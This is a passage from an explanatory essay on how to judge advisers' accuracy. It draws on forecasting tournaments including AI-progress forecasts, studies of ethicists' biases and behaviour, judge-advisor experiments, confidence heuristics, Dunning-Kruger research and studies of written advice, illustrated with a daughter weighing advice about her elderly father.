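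That conclusion is a little stronger than their data support. With 13 to 25 people in a group, even a useful correlation would often fail to reach significance. In nine of the 12 correlations, the better-regarded experts tended to be more accurate. Pooling the six workshops, with more weight on the larger ones, gives a correlation of about 0.19 before the discussion, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.37. At 0.19, the better regarded of two experts would be the more accurate about 56% of the time. The true link between standing and skill may be somewhat stronger, because a handful of questions gives only a rough measure of skill. Reputation among colleagues is probably a slightly better guide to accuracy than chance.

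*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar exercise about the Great Barrier Reef with 76 participants. Their accuracy did not differ clearly by title, employer or age, but the 54 who had published at least one technical report or paper were better calibrated than the 22 who had not.

Nearly everyone in these comparisons had some relevant training. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts usually estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. So the daughter has good reason to listen to the doctor rather than a neighbour about broken hips, but his seniority is little help in deciding whether to believe him or a younger doctor who disagrees.

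She may do better to consult several people. In all six workshops, answers improved on average after the discussion. The group's average answer was then about as accurate as the best-regarded person's first answers, or more accurate, although in one workshop that person was slightly more accurate. To use this method, she would ask the doctor and the social worker for separate estimates of the chance of another fall, show each of them the other's estimate and reasons, and ask again.

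### When experience produces skill

Psychologists disagreed for years about whether to trust the intuitions of experienced people. Gary Klein had studied professionals who made good decisions under pressure, while Daniel Kahneman had studied the biases that lead people astray. When they tried to work out where each of them was right, they found that they largely agreed, as they report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They recommend judging how good an intuition is likely to be by how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. The person's confidence is not a reliable guide. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler say researchers agree that expertise in decision making exists, but only under specifiable conditions.

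An environment is regular if the same signs usually come before the same results. To learn from it, a person also needs practice and quick, clear feedback. If either is missing, long experience may only make people more confident.

Weather forecasters have both useful cues to rain, such as pressure and cloud patterns, and quick feedback. As Burgman and colleagues point out, each prediction belongs to a particular forecaster, who sees within days whether it came true. Lichtenstein and colleagues' review of calibration research includes almost 25,000 forecasts of rain or snow made in Chicago over four years in the 1970s. At each level of confidence, it rained or snowed about as often as the forecasters had said it would.

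Doctors diagnosing a cough are in a worse position. Many illnesses cause the same symptoms, and the doctor may never learn what was wrong with a patient who recovers or goes elsewhere. Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe a study in which doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough. When the doctors were most confident, putting the chance at about 88%, fewer than 20% of the patients had pneumonia. Some of this gap may reflect caution, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, but a patient who took the 88% at face value would still have been badly misled.

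A profession can meet the conditions for some of its judgements but not others. A doctor who sets a broken wrist sees on the next X-ray whether it has healed straight. The same doctor may get a distorted picture of how old people manage at home, because those who fall again come back to the hospital and those who do well don't. The social worker sees clients in good weeks as well as bad ones, but may lose touch with those who move into care homes. The daughter could ask both how they usually find out what happened to people like her father.

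### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are a harsher test, since the field changes quickly and its past is a poor guide to its future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group whose chief scientist is Tetlock, asked 169 superforecasters and specialists for predictions about threats to humanity and related subjects. The answers to 38 of the 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compares them with the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

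Specialists answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change, or one that predicted current trends would continue. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that the median was more accurate than the trend rule.

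Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. They were asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This happened in July 2025, an outcome that specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this question and three about scores on AI tests, specialists gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

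A single surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, could account for all four AI outcomes, so the specialists' misses are closer to one large error than to four. Had the outcomes been independent, the specialists' probabilities would have implied about a one in 500 chance of all four happening, which would be strong evidence that they had forecast badly.

It is also unclear how much of the specialists' greater accuracy about AI came from knowledge. Specialists were more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology too, and that optimism made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may simply tend to be optimistic about the technologies they work on, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the technology does well.

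The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that answers new questions every month. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

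The test's problems change over time, though, and the institute warns that scores on later sets may be lower. The question will still resolve at 33% or more, because it asks for the best score. A reader commented that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. If those problems are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. Even the lower end is slightly above the experts' forecast of 14%, but the result is much weaker evidence of how far off they were than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. He is on the panel and had forecast 23% for the end of 2026.

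The panel also forecast the longest software tasks that AI systems would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. In May 2026, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd notes, however, that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

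An adviser's good record is strong evidence about more questions of the same kind, but weaker evidence about different ones. Superforecasters did so badly here despite having the best record anyone had measured on political events. Feedback doesn't always fix this quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in contests the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, machine learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters went on underestimating progress.

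A forecaster's track record may be no help at all in judging their answers to questions that nobody can check for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters did not lean towards either the pessimists or the optimists, so following them would not settle the dispute between the two groups.

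### Professional ethicists

Researchers can't score ethicists the way Tetlock scored political experts, because no later event shows whether a moral judgment was right. Ethicists also lack the feedback that weather forecasters get, so Kahneman and Klein's account gives little reason to expect experience alone to improve their moral intuitions. Singer instead bases his case for moral experts on reflection and skill in argument. If he is right, morally irrelevant details should at least sway ethicists less than they sway other people.

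Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by changing the order in which people read moral dilemmas. They compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. In some of the dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you intervene. One version lets you switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person, and another requires you to push someone in front of it. Many people accept switching but reject pushing. The doctrine of double effect offers a reason for this, since it holds that causing a death as a side effect can be permissible when using a death as the means is not. Other dilemmas concerned whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, and whether a careless driver who kills a child is more to blame than an equally careless one who is lucky.

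The order of the cases affected the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, even though philosophers are supposed to use principles to correct their reactions to cases. Someone who has just condemned the push may judge the switch equally bad and then see no need for a principle that separates them, while someone who accepted the switch first may want one.

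Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better. They again varied the order of trolley cases, and they also varied the wording of a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, describing the same policy as saving 200 of them or as letting 400 die. Philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case did not help. Those who said they already knew the problems, had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue did no better.

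Some critics reply that order effects needn't be mistakes, because people may learn something from the first case that bears on the second. This could explain why people's verdict on the switch case depends on whether they read the push case first. The reply is less convincing for order effects on people's views of general principles, because by then everyone had read the same cases, and if the cases were simply evidence, their order should no longer matter.

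Later studies have confirmed the order effects, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous. The philosophers Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Ethicists showed some of them too, but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases. This suggests that training may help a little with certain errors, but ethicists are still far from the immunity that philosophers would need for their intuitions to settle arguments.

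These experiments can reveal error even when no one knows the right answer. Suppose 70% of philosophers approve of an act when they read the cases in one order and 50% approve when they read them in the other. If researchers assigned the order at random, at least 20% of the philosophers would have given a different verdict in the other order. No moral theory makes an act right or wrong according to which case a philosopher read first, so a verdict that changes with the order reveals an error. Ordinary disagreement is weaker evidence of error, since someone might say that each person is right by the standards of his or her own outlook.

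Passing such a test proves much less. A philosopher who always saves the most lives and another who always refuses to kill would both pass, although they would give opposite answers to every trolley case. The tests also measure fairly quick verdicts on artificial puzzles. An ethicist who advises a hospital can ask questions, look up the facts and talk to colleagues, and nobody has shown that order matters as much in that setting.

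*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) bears on whether studying ethics improves how people behave. It reports a survey of 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, in five American states. The survey covered eight matters, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, giving blood, answering students' emails and giving to charity. For some of these, the researchers could compare people's answers with what they had actually done.

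Ethicists held stricter views on some issues, but they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. Views differed most on eating meat. About 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of those professors. With groups of this size, the study would usually miss a difference in behaviour of less than about 15 percentage points, so studying ethics might still improve behaviour modestly.

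Schwitzgebel also found that ethicists were no more likely than other philosophers to pay their conference fees when the organisers relied on honesty, as *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Role of the Philosopher* recounts. For some years he and Rust led all the published quantitative research on this question. In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and also found that ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and reported acting on them.

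The surveys of ethicists' behaviour are weaker evidence about their advice than the order effects are. An ethicist who eats beef can still be right that eating it is wrong, just as a doctor who smokes can be right that smoking causes cancer. The gap between belief and behaviour is more worrying if ethicists use their skill in argument to excuse what they already wanted to do, because they could also make excuses for the people they advise. The surveys can't distinguish this from ordinary weakness of will. If the daughter consults an ethicist about her father, she will learn little about the ethicist's advice from whether he calls his own mother. She could learn something by describing the case to him again a month later, starting with her father's wishes instead of his falls, and checking whether the advice changes.

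## Laboratory experiments with advisers of known accuracy

Once forecasters have public scores, anyone can rank them. Most people who take advice have no scores to look at and must form an impression from a few encounters. Psychologists test these impressions in experiments where they decide in advance how accurate each adviser will be. They call the usual set-up the judge–adviser system. The version that Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) used in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* goes like this:

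1. Two boxes of dots appear on a screen for about a sixth of a second. The participant says which box has more dots and how sure they are.
2. A photograph of one of four advisers appears, and a voice gives an opinion, such as "I think it was on the right".
3. The participant answers again and can change the answer, the confidence or both.
4. Half of the participants hear a tone whenever their final answer is wrong. The others go straight on to the next pair of boxes.
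5. After every 100 questions, participants rate each adviser on qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness.

The advisers are computer programs that give the right answer either 80% or 60% of the time. The computer makes the boxes harder to compare when a participant does well and easier when they do badly, so that everyone's first answers are right about 71% of the time. This stops participants who are good at comparing boxes from seeming to be better judges of advisers.

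In other experiments, people estimate dates or distances, and the advice comes from people who did the same task earlier. The advice is usually an answer with no reasons, so these experiments show what people can learn about advisers from their answers alone.

### Noticing a bad adviser

Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, asked 160 students to estimate distances by air between European capitals. Each student had one adviser, who was either the best or the worst of 76 people who had done the task before. Half the students learned their adviser's rank. At the end, all 160 estimated how far off their adviser's answers had been on average.

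| | Actual average error | Students' estimate, rank known | Students' estimate, rank unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adviser | 22% | 22% | 37% |
| Worst adviser | 146% | 58% | 49% |

Among students who knew nothing about their adviser except the advice, those with the best adviser rated their adviser only 12 points higher for accuracy than those with the worst adviser did. The real gap was 124 points. Even students who knew their adviser had come last out of 76 thought the advice was much better than it was.

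Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, suggest that people recognise very bad advice because it is implausible. Schultze and colleagues give the example of someone who has no idea whether London is 1,500 or 2,000 kilometres from Rome but can still see that 30,000 must be wrong. This would explain a result from another of their experiments, in which students guessed the weights of objects such as a hammer. Each student had one adviser and knew that adviser's rank. The best adviser was off by 33%, the middling one by 150% and the worst by 523%. Students with the worst adviser rated their advice as significantly less accurate than the other two groups rated theirs, but the ratings of those two groups did not differ significantly. With about 33 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the best adviser and the middling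 one.

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form opinions of advisers quickly, and that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. This asymmetry need not be a bias. Suppose an adviser is right either 90% or 60% of the time, and you don't know which. Each right answer multiplies the odds that you have the better adviser by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, so it takes four right answers to make up for one wrong one. The order of the answers shouldn't matter, though, so it is an error never to forgive an early mistake.

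### Using advice less well than judging it

People can judge advice correctly and still make poor use of it. In *Using Advice and Assessing Its Quality*, researchers combined advice from four sources with a formula based on each participant's estimates of how likely each source's advice was to be right. The result was more accurate than the participant's own judgement. It made no difference whether participants assessed the advice before or after using it. The researchers think combining several pieces of advice in one's head is harder than assessing them one at a time.

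This suggests the simple remedy of writing down how much you trust each adviser and then calculating a weighted average of their estimates. Suppose the doctor puts the chance that the father will fall again at 60% and the social worker at 30%. If the daughter trusts the doctor's estimate twice as much, her answer should be (2 × 60% + 30%) ÷ 3, or 50%.

The best-known failure to use advice well is that people move too little towards it, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Phoebe Bailey and colleagues estimated the average weight of advice at about 0.39, where 0.5 would mean averaging one's own estimate with the adviser's.

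Whether 0.39 is too low depends on the adviser. If neither person's estimates are systematically too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the best weight is:

S² ÷ (S² + A²)

S is the typical size of your own errors and A is the typical size of the adviser's, both measured as root mean squares. The table shows your typical error after taking advice as a percentage of your typical error without it.

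| Adviser's errors | Best weight | Your error at the best weight | Your error at a weight of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the size of yours | 0.80 | 45% | 64% |
| The same size | 0.50 | 71% | 72% |
| Twice the size | 0.20 | 89% | 99% |

If an adviser is as good as you are, discounting their advice by the average amount barely reduces your accuracy. If the adviser is much better, you lose a lot of accuracy. *Context of advice*, a chapter of a thesis on advice taking, points out that even someone who gives an expert's estimate the same weight as their own is discounting it. The average weight of 0.39 is too high for advice from someone much worse than you.

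People can also reach the same average weight in different ways. *Seeking advice* reports that people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases, although averaging usually works best. Someone who keeps her own estimate 61% of the time and adopts the adviser's the other 39% has an average weight of 0.39 too. But if the two estimates are equally accurate and she chooses between them at random, she gains no accuracy from the advice.

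Discounting advice adds more error when there are several advisers. Yaniv et al. (2012) report that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. With eight independent advisers who are all as accurate as you, your own estimate should get only a ninth of the weight. If you gave the advisers a total weight of 0.39 instead of eight ninths, your typical error would be almost twice as large as it needed to be.

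People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for anyone else's. They may also be cautious because caution is useful outside the laboratory. Participants in one of the dot experiments read that advice "is there to help you", according to *Psychology of advisor choice*, another chapter of the same thesis, but people have no such assurance about advice from a salesman. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, also from the thesis, argues that discounting looks like an error only if one ignores participants' lives outside the experiment, where too much trust can be very harmful. This is a good defence of discounting as a general habit, but the habit doesn't help people when their adviser is well informed and has nothing to gain.

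In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) found that even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Participants took more advice from people with more experience than they had. So people do favor better advisers, but they may still take too little advice from the best and too much from the worst.

The weight of advice also misses some of the adviser's influence. In the distance experiment, students with the best adviser were off by about 62% in their first estimates before receiving any advice. After advice on other distances, their first estimates were off by 34%, and seeing the advice on the distance they were estimating reduced this to 26%. The students had probably noticed that their answers were generally too high or too low, and about three-quarters of the improvement came from correcting this. Since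 the weight of advice measures only the move from the first estimate to the final one, a student who had learned a lot from the adviser could appear to be ignoring him. Advice from the worst adviser did not significantly harm students' later first estimates.

### Learning with and without feedback

Each question in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment has only two possible answers, so participants who hear the tones can work out which one was right. Participants without tones can only compare the advice with what they think they saw. They will agree with an 80% accurate adviser only about eight percentage points more often than with a 60% accurate one. Over the 100 times each participant met each adviser, counting agreements would give a participant about an 88% chance of ranking the two advisers correctly, compared with more than 99% for a participant who used the tones to count each adviser's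 right answers.

Participants rated the more accurate advisers higher and changed their minds more in response to them. Neither effect differed significantly between participants who heard feedback tones and those who didn't. This is fairly good evidence that people can learn about advisers without feedback, but weak evidence that they learn equally well without it. Each group had only 23 people, and in the group without tones, the difference in influence was statistically significant but the difference in ratings narrowly missed significance.

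Pescetelli and Yeung think that people give more weight to an adviser's agreement on questions where they feel sure of their own answer. People could learn faster this way than by counting every agreement equally, because an adviser who disagrees with them when they are certain is probably wrong, while a disagreement when they are guessing is very weak evidence.

Suppose the participant is right 90% of the time on the half of the questions where she feels sure, and 52% of the time on the rest. When she feels sure, she will agree with the better adviser 74% of the time and with the worse one 58% of the time, a gap of 16 points, compared with eight across all 100 questions. If she counts agreements on only those 50 questions, her chance of ranking the advisers correctly rises from about 88% to about 96%, but this works only if she can tell when she is likely to be right.

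It also works only if the advisers' errors are independent of hers. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung removed this condition by setting accuracy and agreement separately. Participants answered about seven in ten questions correctly. The table shows what two of the advisers did, on average, over ten questions.

| | Accurate adviser who often disagrees | Inaccurate adviser who often agrees |
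|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the participant is right (7 questions) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Agrees when the participant is wrong (3 questions) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total agreement | 60% | 80% |
| Total accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The two advisers agree with the participant equally often when she is right. They differ only when she is wrong, where the accurate adviser corrects nearly all of her mistakes and the inaccurate one repeats them. Participants without tones rated advisers by agreement and showed no sign of rating the accurate ones higher. Accuracy still had a small, only just statistically significant effect on how far they followed the advice. Participants with tones gave much more credit for accuracy, but also gave some extra credit for agreement.

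A third experiment tested directly whether people take their own confidence into account when judging advisers. All three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall. The "bias-sharing" adviser agreed more when participants had been sure of a right answer, the "anti-bias" adviser agreed more when they had been unsure of one, and the "unbiased" adviser agreed equally often in both cases. Participants with tones rated the anti-bias adviser highest, perhaps because support is more useful when you are in doubt. Those without tones rated the bias-sharing adviser highest, as the theory predicts, but they did not rate the anti-bias adviser lowest, which it also predicts.

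People also need to decide whom to ask. Across nine experiments, Jaquiery and Yeung let 360 participants get to know two advisers and then choose between them on each new question. The questions were about dots or about dates in twentieth-century history. The table shows how often participants chose the adviser named first.

| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
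| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| Agrees more or agrees less | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate or agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

With feedback, participants strongly preferred the more accurate adviser and showed no clear preference for the one who agreed with them more often. Without it, in both tasks they preferred the adviser who agreed with them more often, but they preferred the more accurate one only in the dots task. The date questions were harder, and participants got only 59% of them right. As a result, the more accurate adviser agreed with them just four percentage points more often than the less accurate one, and they had only 15 questions in which to notice the difference.

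In the last row, people without feedback had no average preference between the agreeing adviser and the accurate one, though individuals ranged from always choosing one to always choosing the other. This is surprising because they should have preferred the agreeing adviser if agreement was their only guide. Some people may have distrusted an adviser who nearly always agreed with them, or suspected flattery when the adviser agreed with what they knew was a guess. Others may have picked a favourite for no good reason. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

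### Confidence as a cue

People also treat an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, and Paul Price and Eric Stone found evidence for it in 2004. They showed participants forecasts from two imaginary financial advisers about whether various stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities and to think him more knowledgeable.

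Relying on advisers' confidence makes sense when confident advisers are more often right. *Trust is a two way street* calls the link between confidence and accuracy weak to nonexistent, and reports that people rely on confidence even when advisers exaggerate it to gain influence. But even if confidence is a poor guide to which adviser is best, it can still indicate which of one adviser's answers are more likely to be right. Two doctors may be equally accurate even though one is often sure and the other rarely is, while each is right more often when sure.

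In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, two of the four advisers said "I'm sure" on half of the questions and were always right when they did. The other two said it just as often, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. Participants rated the first two higher, and sounding sure increased the influence of these two more than that of the others. One of the first two was right only one time in five when unsure, so on a question with two possible answers, it was best to choose the opposite of what he hesitantly advised.

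Confidence can make an adviser less credible once an error is exposed. In a 2007 study, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge the credibility of witnesses in a mock trial. A confident witness seemed more credible than a hesitant one until part of the testimony proved wrong. The error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail, and the less confident witness could then seem more credible. This was sound reasoning, because a witness who is sure of one false detail may be just as sure of other false details.

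Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found in 2013 that participants who could see how accurate advisers had been gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident and wrong. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying the performance data that would have revealed any errors.

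Overconfident people don't always lose credibility when others see their errors. In experiments that Tenney and colleagues published in 2019, people who had expressed their overconfidence in words lost standing once others learned how they had performed. People who had shown it only through their manner mostly kept their advantage, because they had made no claim that anyone could hold against them. For example, a doctor who says he is 95% sure has made a claim that listeners can check, unlike one who only has a firm voice and a reassuring smile.

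In *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, Woo (2025) reports that participants often became less sure of an answer after an adviser hesitantly agreed with it, although such agreement should normally count as mild support for the answer. This happened most consistently when participants had been much more confident than an expert adviser. They may have reasoned that if an expert found the question difficult, they had probably missed something. In five other experiments, however, participants paid little attention to whether an adviser's way of expressing doubt suited the kind of uncertainty in the question. This suggests that people notice how much doubt an adviser has more readily than whether it is the right kind.

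### Knowing too little to notice

An advice taker who overestimates her own knowledge will be too quick to reject advice she disagrees with. Pescetelli and Yeung note that research consistently finds that people who feel sure of their own answer ask for less advice and follow less of it. This does no harm if the people who feel sure are usually right.

Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in 1999 that people who know little about a subject often don't realise it, because they need the same knowledge to give good answers and to recognise them. In one of their studies, students at Cornell University took a grammar test. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored better than only 10% of their classmates but thought their grammar was better than that of 67%.

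Some weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back and marked five tests by other students. The marks that the top students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the correct marks, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. The researchers had chosen the tests to show the whole range of ability, so that everyone could see how they compared. Afterwards, the top students correctly raised their estimates of themselves, but the bottom students did not lower theirs.

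Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that regression to the mean could explain much of the famous gap between self-estimates and scores. Self-estimates are only loosely related to test scores, so people with extreme scores will usually give less extreme self-estimates, regardless of how well they know themselves. Most people also think they are above average. Suppose the average person claims to be better than 65% of others, and self-estimates rise by one point for every five points of actual rank. Students in the bottom quarter, who average the 12.5th percentile, will claim to be better than about 57% of others. Students in the top quarter, who average the 87.5th percentile, will claim about 72%. The weakest students will look deluded and the best will look modest, even though the same rule produced both estimates and neither group has more insight.

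Later studies have tried to separate this effect from a real lack of insight. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared 929 people's self-rated and measured intelligence in 2020, using methods whose results regression to the mean should not distort. They found little sign that people with low scores were especially bad at rating themselves. Rachel Jansen and colleagues gave grammar and logic questions to several thousand people and reported in 2021 that low scorers were worse at telling whether their own answers were right. So the gap in Kruger and Dunning's graphs exaggerates low scorers' lack of insight, but they probably do have somewhat less insight than high scorers, at least for some skills.

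The objection is weaker against the marking result than against the self-estimates, because regression to the mean can't explain why the bottom students marked other people's tests less accurately. If luck had put some students in the wrong group, the groups would have looked more alike. The samples were small, though, and it isn't surprising that people who know little grammar are poor at marking it. For someone choosing an adviser, this is still the most important finding, because she can choose badly even if she judges her own ability accurately.

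Dunning has since argued that people find it easier to recognise those who know less than they do than those who know more. He calls this the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet whom nobody believed. It can arise when people judge others' answers by comparing them with their own. For example, a student who gets six out of ten grammar questions right and marks other students' work against her own answers will give a perfect paper six out of ten, because she will mark four correct answers as wrong. She will give ten to a classmate who made the same four mistakes. Similarly, in a computer simulation by Pescetelli and Yeung in which agents judged one another without feedback, the agents with the least accurate judgement were the worst at telling accurate agents from inaccurate ones.

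Schultze and colleagues report some evidence that the people who most need advice gain most from it. In another experiment with distances, students who had made the largest errors before receiving advice improved most afterwards. But regression to the mean could also produce this result, since people whose early errors were unusually large tend to do better later even without advice. Comparing groups is safer, and students who received advice made more accurate first estimates on later questions than students who received none. People with no special knowledge of distances could therefore learn from advisers whose quality they had no information about.

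Instruction may also help. In another of Kruger and Dunning's studies, a short lesson in logic made weak students better at judging which of their answers were right. This is only indirect evidence about advice, because the students were assessing their own work. But it gives the daughter a reason to ask the doctor how he judges the risk of a fall, as well as what he thinks of her father's chances.

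## Experiments on written advice and what makes it look good

Unlike a bare answer such as "on the right", advice written in sentences lets people notice how much of it there is, whether it makes sense and whether it fits what they already think. Some of these features may have little to do with whether the advice works. To find out which ones people rely on, researchers have to measure how good the advice is separately from how good it seems.

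### Tips from the best players

In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) used a game called Word Scramble. Players have 60 seconds to find words in a four-by-four grid of letters. Each letter must touch the next, and players can't use a square twice in the same word.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice* describes how the studies went. In the first, more than 1,100 people played three rounds and then said whose advice they would like. They strongly preferred the best players. The second study tested whether they were right to:

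1. A hundred people played six rounds, wrote advice for future players and rated their own advice. The best players thought they had given the best advice.
2. Another 2,085 people played one round. Some of them then read the advice of one adviser, whom the researchers had picked at random, and the rest read nothing.
3. Everyone played five more rounds.

People who received advice played better afterwards and tended to keep improving. Practice also improves play, but it should help people equally whichever adviser they happened to get. Those who read the best players' advice improved no more than those who read anyone else's, but they thought it had helped them more, even though nobody had told them how well their adviser played. The researchers found a similar pattern with darts.

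This is good evidence against a strong link between playing well and advising well, but the study could have missed a weak one. If about half of the 2,085 people received advice, each adviser had only about ten readers. A study of that size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09 between advisers' scores and their readers' later scores. In a game where most differences between players are unrelated to advice, even a smaller correlation might mean that some advisers were noticeably better than others.

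To find out why the best players' advice seemed better, the researchers asked two assistants who didn't know the study's purpose to score the advice on seven features. These included how authoritative, articulate and obvious it was, how easy it was to act on, and how many suggestions it contained. The best players had written more suggestions, and the number of suggestions was the only feature that consistently predicted both how helpful readers found the advice and how much they thought they had improved. It did not predict how much the advice actually helped.

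It can be reasonable to prefer a long list of suggestions. If each suggestion independently has a one in five chance of being useful, a list of three has a 49% chance of containing at least one useful suggestion, and a list of eight has an 83% chance. But someone who has time to try only one, and can't tell which is best, has a 20% chance of picking a useful one from either list. Levari and colleagues think something like this may have happened in their game. They also suggest that skilled players overlook basic points they no longer have to think about, and that some explain things badly.

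Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, points out that readers with more time might have benefited from the longer lists. Levari and colleagues accept that their results concern advice on how to do something. A rich investor who can't teach anyone to invest may still be worth listening to about what to buy. Levari and colleagues also warn against concluding that an adviser's performance is never a useful sign of good advice.

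The daughter needs advice on whether her father should move, which is a question of what to do, and on preventing falls at home, which is largely a question of how. If the doctor gives her a leaflet with 14 suggestions and the social worker tells her only to take up the hall rug and leave a light on at night, the leaflet will probably seem more helpful. She could ask the doctor which two of the 14 to do first.

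### Financial advice from actors

Word Scramble players had little chance to see in advance which tips would work, but some financial questions have a right answer that an informed person can recognise on hearing it. In *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014) showed 1,274 Australians videos of two actors playing financial advisers. The actors gave scripted, opposite recommendations on four subjects, and participants chose whose advice they would follow. Each correct choice earned them an entry in a draw for A$50.

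One question was what to do with an unexpected inheritance if you have a large credit card debt. The good adviser said to pay off the debt, because it costs far more in interest than savings earn. The bad adviser said to ignore the debt for now and put the money in a savings account.

Participants chose the good advice 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Before the main experiment, the researchers asked 240 other people to label separate pieces of advice good or bad. The first two columns of the table count only the piece each person read first, before seeing the opposite view. The third column gives a prediction, based on these labels and signal detection theory, of how often people would choose the good advice if they heard both sides. The last column shows how often they did.

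| Subject | Accepted good advice | Accepted bad advice | Predicted to choose good advice | Chose good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying off a credit card | 92% | 20% | 94% | 93% |
| Merging retirement accounts | 94% | 31% | 93% | 90% |
| Spreading money across shares | 80% | 38% | 79% | 81% |
| Choosing an index fund with low fees | 67% | 38% | 70% | 68% |

The predictions are all within three percentage points of the results, which suggests that people used much the same ability in both tasks. A second opinion also helped. When people read bad advice about merging accounts on its own, 31% accepted it, but only 10% chose it over the good advice. The benefit was smaller for advice about fund fees, where the share who went along with the bad advice fell only from 38% to 32%.

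Participants had trouble with fund fees, even though the bad advice nearly contradicted itself. Both advisers explained that index funds all try to match the overall share market and are almost identical. The good adviser concluded that there was no reason to pay more for the same thing, while the bad one said "you get what you pay for" and recommended avoiding the cheap funds. Participants scored 68%, which means that only 36% knew the answer if the rest guessed.

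In an earlier draft, *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (2013), Agnew, Bateman and colleagues reported that people chose better if they were older, more numerate or had made good financial decisions in the past. About 41% of the participants had university degrees, roughly twice the share in the Australian population, so the public might do a little worse than 83%.

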